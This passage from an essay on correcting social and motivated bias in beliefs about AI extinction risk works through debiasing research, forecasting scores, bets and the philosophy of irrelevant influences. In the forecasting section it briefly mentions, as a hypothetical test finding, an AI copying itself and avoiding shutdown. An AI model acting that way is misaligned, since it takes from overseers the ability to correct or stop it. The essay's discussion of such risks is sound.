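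Later evidence is less encouraging. Other researchers compared three techniques in a preregistered experiment and found little evidence that considering the opposite made people less likely to seek out information they agreed with. Teaching people about bias did not clearly help either, but a technique based on social norms did. None of the three significantly reduced the bias that Lord and his colleagues had reduced, people's tendency to judge evidence by whether it suited them. Considering the opposite takes little enough effort to be worth doing, but Nadia shouldn't assume that it has removed her bias. If norms work better than private effort, spending time with people who respect a change of mind may help her more than any mental exercise.

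Training may help too. In earlier experiments, a single session with a computer game or an instructional video reduced several biases, with medium to large effects. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues tested most of the national risk analysts in one European country, who forecast dangers such as war and pandemics. Training reduced the analysts' confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. The analysts' work is more like forecasting AI risk than most jobs are, but being less biased does not necessarily make them right about a danger without precedent.

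### Stating the other side's case

In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed an "ideological Turing test" of whether people understand their opponents. A person writes as if they held the opposing view, and judges try to tell their writing from that of people who really hold it. For example, Nadia could write a page explaining why AI will not cause extinction and mix it with pages by three robotics engineers. She passes if other engineers pick out hers no more than one time in four, the rate expected by chance.

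The test is a good check on whether she is rejecting a caricature, because failing it shows her that she doesn't know what she is rejecting. Passing it doesn't show that her own credence is free of social influence. Little research has directly tested whether taking the test reduces bias, and there is some reason to expect a small effect. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the sceptics and the concerned could state each other's best arguments accurately, and they still ended far apart.

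Julia Galef's book *The Scout Mindset* (2021) recommends several thought experiments for catching one's own bias. In the "selective skeptic test", people ask how credible they would find a piece of evidence if it supported the other side. Lord and his colleagues gave nearly the same instruction, so their results lend the test some support. In the "conformity test", people imagine that everyone around them has changed their minds and ask whether they would still hold their view. In the "outsider test", they imagine arriving in their situation without any prior commitments.

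Researchers have done little direct testing of the conformity and outsider tests, and a person who wants to keep a belief can imagine whatever answer lets them keep it. In the conformity test, Nadia should also imagine that her colleagues cannot give a reason for changing their minds. Otherwise, she might follow them because they seem to have learned something.

### Observations, forecasts and bets

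Probability theory supports naming in advance what would change one's mind. If an observation would raise a credence, its absence must lower it, though perhaps only slightly. Nadia could use the METR question from the adversarial collaboration, about whether testers will find by 2030 that an AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down. Suppose she puts the chance of such a finding at 60% if AI is going to cause extinction this century and at 20% if it isn't. The finding would triple her odds of extinction, raising her estimate from 40% to 67%. Its absence would halve them, lowering her estimate to 25%. She would be inconsistent if she said that the finding would raise her estimate but its absence would leave it at 40%.

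With the same likelihoods, Daniel would go from 1% to about 3% if METR reported the finding and to 0.5% if it didn't. He would be equally inconsistent if he found its absence reassuring but said that no finding could worry him.

Nadia and Daniel can also use these numbers to record forecasts. Nadia should put the chance of the finding at 36% (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2) and Daniel at about 20%. Forecasting tournaments commonly grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result. The result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If METR reports the finding, Nadia scores 0.64², or 0.41, and Daniel scores 0.63. If it doesn't, she scores 0.13 and he scores 0.04. One question is therefore weak evidence of which of them is the better forecaster, and they would need dozens to find out.

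The best evidence on training comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team that Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers helped to lead in a forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence from 2011 to 2015. The researchers randomly assigned some forecasters to about an hour of training in probability, including how to base a first estimate on the frequency of similar events. Over the four years, the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 11% better than untrained forecasters' scores. It is less clear how much the scoring itself helped, because everyone received scores. People who made more forecasts did better, but they may have been keener to begin with. Also, the questions were about world politics, and most had answers within a year.

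A bet adds a cost to being wrong, so it has the same uses and limits as the payments for accurate answers. Someone who bets on extinction cannot collect after winning, so in 2017 Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky promised to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030.

If $100 would otherwise earn 2% a year above inflation, it would grow to about $129 over the 13 years. Yudkowsky's side of the bet is then worth taking for the money only if he puts the chance of survival below 65% (129/200), so that he expects to repay less than $129 on average. Caplan's side is worth taking for anyone who puts that chance above 65%, so taking it wouldn't distinguish someone who thinks doom by 2030 has a 30% chance from someone who thinks it impossible. The $100 is also little enough to spend on a gesture. Yudkowsky joked that he had made the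 bet to exploit Caplan's record of winning.

### When a circle has shaped a belief

Suppose Nadia concludes from the record that she would be much less worried if she had taken a job she was once offered at a robotics laboratory. Dismissing her belief on that ground alone would be the genetic fallacy, but the discovery might still be a reason for her to hold the belief less firmly. Philosophers disagree about when such a discovery should lower a person's confidence.

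*You just believe that because* (White 2010) starts with White's belief that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy, which he holds because he remembers that the baby is called Owen. The memory helps cause his belief and is also a ground for it, since Owen is usually a boy's name. Nadia's choice of employer is a cause of her belief but not a ground for it. Philosophers call such a cause an irrelevant influence.

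*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) discusses the best-known example. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation from Oxford tended to accept a distinction between statements true by their meaning, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements true because of how the world is. Those from Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found this disturbing, because having studied at Oxford was no reason to think the distinction sound.

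One response is to change nothing. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin suggested that people with good reasons for a belief can consider themselves lucky that their upbringing led them to it. Vavova objects that this would let people ignore overwhelming evidence of their own mistakes. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt it, even though the hypnosis is not evidence about Maine's capital.

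By Vavova's account, White argues that an irrelevant influence on a belief cannot undermine it by itself, and that any force the influence seems to have comes from something else, such as disagreement. On this view, Nadia should be troubled that intelligent robotics engineers disagree with her. If she has already allowed for that, learning how she came by her own view gives her no further reason to doubt it. White is also skeptical that people should have to prove their reasoning reliable without relying on it. Nobody could do that for all their beliefs at once, so he concludes that people must sometimes use their own reasoning to judge whether it is reliable.

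Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, holds that people should become less confident in a belief only if whatever influenced it put them at risk of breaking their own standards of reasoning. He compares this to a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia. Hypoxia, a lack of oxygen, impairs judgement while everything still feels normal, so she should trust her calculation less, even if it is right.

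Elga applies this to two versions of Cohen's story. In one, Oxford and Harvard teach the same standards, but students at each are too uncritical of their own professors' arguments. A graduate who learns this should lose confidence. In the other, the universities teach different standards, and students apply them perfectly. Elga thinks a graduate who learns this may keep his belief, though Elga admits it would feel unsettling. He argues that if it were never reasonable to stand by a judgement that a coin toss had determined, no reasonable person could discover that a coin toss had determined how she judges, which he finds absurd.

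On Elga's view, Nadia should ask whether she has accepted arguments from her director that she would have criticized if a stranger had made them. If so, she has broken her own standards and should lower her credence. But if her group taught her to trust long chains of theory, which the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration distrusted, she has acquired a different standard, and Elga would let her keep her credence at 40%. In practice, she may find it hard to tell whether her group has changed her standards or just made her careless about applying them.

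Vavova's rule requires people to revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. She imagines people who read data on whether pets help chronically ill patients and find it convincing. The experimenters then reveal that they used hidden images to make half of the participants misread the data, but they don't say which half. Each participant now has about a 50% chance of having been misled, and can't dismiss that chance by replying that the data were convincing. The experimenters might also be under some hidden influence, but they have no evidence of it, so they needn't revise their beliefs.

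Under this rule Cohen should lose confidence, because he thought Oxford and Harvard equally good at training philosophers. If equally good universities reliably produce opposite opinions, something other than the truth is shaping them, and he can't assume that this happened only at Harvard. This would change if he had learned that Harvard's leading philosopher was extremely charismatic and Oxford's was dull. He could judge their charisma without relying on his opinion of the distinction, and the difference would suggest that Harvard students were more likely to have followed their teacher.

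A stricter rule would require people to lose confidence unless they have independent reason to think they are right. Since everyone's beliefs have been shaped by something irrelevant, this rule would lead to doubt about everything, and White and Vavova both reject it for that reason. A person who had to set aside all her beliefs at once would have nothing left to check them with.

Others take positions in between. Silva (2018), in *Etiological information and diminishing justification*, argues that a religious believer who learns that her faith is due to her upbringing can reasonably become slightly less confident. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", in which the discovery doesn't justify giving up the belief but is still a reason to act on the worry. For Nadia, that could mean spending a month with the robotics engineers. Egan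 and Elga (2005), in *I can't believe I'm stupid*, argue that people who learn that their judgement is merely unreliable should hold their beliefs more weakly, but those who learn that it tends to be wrong should suspend judgement altogether.

Vavova's rule seems the most useful for beliefs about AI, because people can often find out whether their circle punishes disagreement without first deciding whether AI is dangerous. The rule is more demanding here than in her milder examples. Strangers moved the Bern students' political opinions by about 19 points in a few minutes, so someone who has spent years among people who all agree about AI has some independent reason to expect error. The strength of that reason depends on what the circle did, so a record of its behavior is useful.

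### Averaging with the person one might have been

Nadia guesses that her credence would be 5% if she had taken the job at the robotics laboratory. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and disagreement*, argues that people should give the conclusions of an epistemic peer, someone they consider equally likely to judge the matter well, the same weight as their own. If Nadia treats the version of herself who took that job as a peer, she should move her credence from 40% to midway between 40% and 5%.

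One way to find it is to average the log-odds, the logarithms of the odds:

- At 40% her odds are 2/3, and the natural logarithm is −0.405.
- At 5% they are 1/19, and the natural logarithm is −2.944.
- The average is −1.675, which corresponds to odds of 0.187 and a credence of 0.187/1.187, or about 16%.

A plain average of 5% and 40% is 22.5%, while averaging their log-odds gives about 16%. Giving both selves equal weight doesn't determine which average to use. Log-odds suit this case because evidence multiplies odds, so equal steps in log-odds represent equal amounts of evidence. Moving from 5% to 16% multiplies the odds by about 3.6, as does moving from 16% to 40%.

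16% is a reasonable answer if three things are true. Nadia must judge, without relying on her view of AI, that the group and the laboratory are equally good places to think about AI. Neither place would have given her relevant evidence that the other would not. Something close to chance, such as which offer arrived first, must have decided where she went. If she joined the safety group because she already understood the problem better than most people, the two selves are not peers.

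According to her record, Nadia has seen test results that the laboratory would not have shown her, and they multiplied her odds by 4. If the engineers would accept those results once they had read them, her other self would also multiply her odds by 4, from 1:19 to 4:19 (17%). Averaging the log-odds of 40% and 17% gives about 27%. The original 16% gave the tests too little weight because it averaged her estimate with that of someone who had never heard of them.

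She would have learned things at the laboratory too. Suppose its engineers know from experience how often AI systems fail outside controlled conditions. Knowing this would halve her odds, lowering her estimate from 40% to 25%, while her other self's 17% already takes it into account. The midpoint is then about 21%. If each self learns what the other knows before they average their estimates, the remaining gap comes from how they judge the evidence and from the people around them.

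The result also depends on a guess about what she would believe now if she had worked at the laboratory. If her estimate would be 1%, the simple average is about 8%, and if it would be 15%, the average is about 26%. She can improve the guess by asking people with her training who took such jobs what they believe, and by checking what they believed beforehand. She also shouldn't include every belief she might have held in the average. If she had joined a sect that expected the world to end next year, she might now be at 99%, but she has independent reason to think that sects judge such questions badly.

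Daniel can do the same exercise. His estimate is 1%, and he thinks it would be 20% if he had taken a job in AI safety. Averaging the log-odds gives about 5%. If his firm gave him evidence that divides the odds by 5, and safety researchers would accept that evidence if they saw it, the 20% would fall to 5% and the average would be about 2%. He would be wrong to count the senior engineers' jokes as part of that evidence.

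### Contrarianism

People who are afraid of conforming may start to disagree with the majority automatically. Someone who rejects whatever the majority believes depends on it as much as a conformist does, and his opinion is no better as evidence. Believing the opposite of what a group believes makes sense only if the group is wrong more often than right, which is much worse than being unreliable.

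The clearest sign is a credence that changes with the belief's popularity. Suppose a man took extinction from AI seriously in 2012, when hardly anyone did, and lost interest in 2023, when Hinton and Bengio endorsed the concern. If his record's only entry for 2023 is that everyone is talking about it now, he was probably enjoying his distance from the crowd. A sceptic who enjoyed laughing at doomers could make the same mistake in reverse by dropping his scepticism once laughing became common. The third step applies to contrarians too, because their friends may admire them for disagreeing with everyone else.

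Social pressure in a group makes its opinion weaker evidence, but it doesn't show that the opposite opinion is true. Grace gives the example of a world where most people think the Earth is flat and are embarrassed to say otherwise. Their embarrassment would be a reason to distrust the consensus. Still, she thinks it would probably be a bad policy to believe that the Earth is round merely because it might be and because nothing will ever make that belief respectable.

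### Numbers that sound sensible

A person can also choose a credence for how it sounds, such as 5%, which to many people sounds concerned but sane. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky described "anxious underconfidence", in which people expect too little of their own judgement and abilities because they fear failing or seeming to overreach. He thought much apparent modesty is this fear, strengthened by other people's urge to put down anyone who claims more than their rank allows.

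Lewis's defence of epistemic modesty, from the same year, works as a reply. People who think they know better than the experts are usually wrong, and Yudkowsky's advice would encourage a crank as much as a genius. Psychologists have also often found that people are overconfident on hard questions, so fear is not the only thing that distorts their estimates. Yudkowsky was also largely concerned with whether people attempt difficult things, where too much caution wastes opportunities. But someone who stops being anxious about their estimate of extinction risk has no more reason to raise it than to lower it.

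A forecasting record can show which error a person tends to make, though it can't directly check their estimate of extinction risk. Suppose Ruth has given a 10% chance to each of 40 different events. About four should have happened. If ten did, she probably underestimates such events, since chance alone would rarely produce so many. If none did, she has probably been calling things possible to be polite.

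Another sign is a number that stays the same when the question changes. If Daniel gives 1% for extinction by 2040 and also 1% for extinction by 2100, he implies that the sixty years after 2040 add no risk. If Ruth gives 8% for extinction and 8% for any disaster that kills a billion people, she implies that no such disaster would leave survivors. Either might have a defense, but they have more likely picked a number that matches their general feeling about AI risk. Multiplying separate estimates for capability, loss of control and harm makes this harder, though a person can still adjust the estimates until the product sounds right.

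### Suspicion aimed only at opponents

The psychologist Emily Pronin and her colleagues found that people see more bias in others than in themselves. Elga credits them with the contrast between a "biasing" and an "enlightening" influence. Nadia might say that her years in AI safety enlightened her and that the engineers' years in industry biased them. Daniel might say the reverse. Either could be right, but each would need a reason to think so that doesn't depend on who is right about AI.

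One sign of this failure is a long list of the other side's motives and a short list of one's own. Nadia can list what she gains by being worried, including the loyalty of her colleagues and the prospect of having been right all along, and compare the list's length with that of her list for the engineers. She could still be biased even if some of her motives point the other way, as they do for the many people who fear AI but also love technology and would be delighted to learn that it was safe. A biased person in her position would also be inclined to conclude from these mixed motives that motivated reasoning mostly affects the people who dismiss the danger, so the appeal of that conclusion isn't evidence for it.

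A simple remedy is to apply the same standard to both sides. Whenever Nadia dismisses an engineer's statement because of his salary or his friends, she can look for the last statement by a colleague that she could have dismissed for the same reason. If she accepted that one, she should either take the engineer's statement more seriously or check her colleague's.
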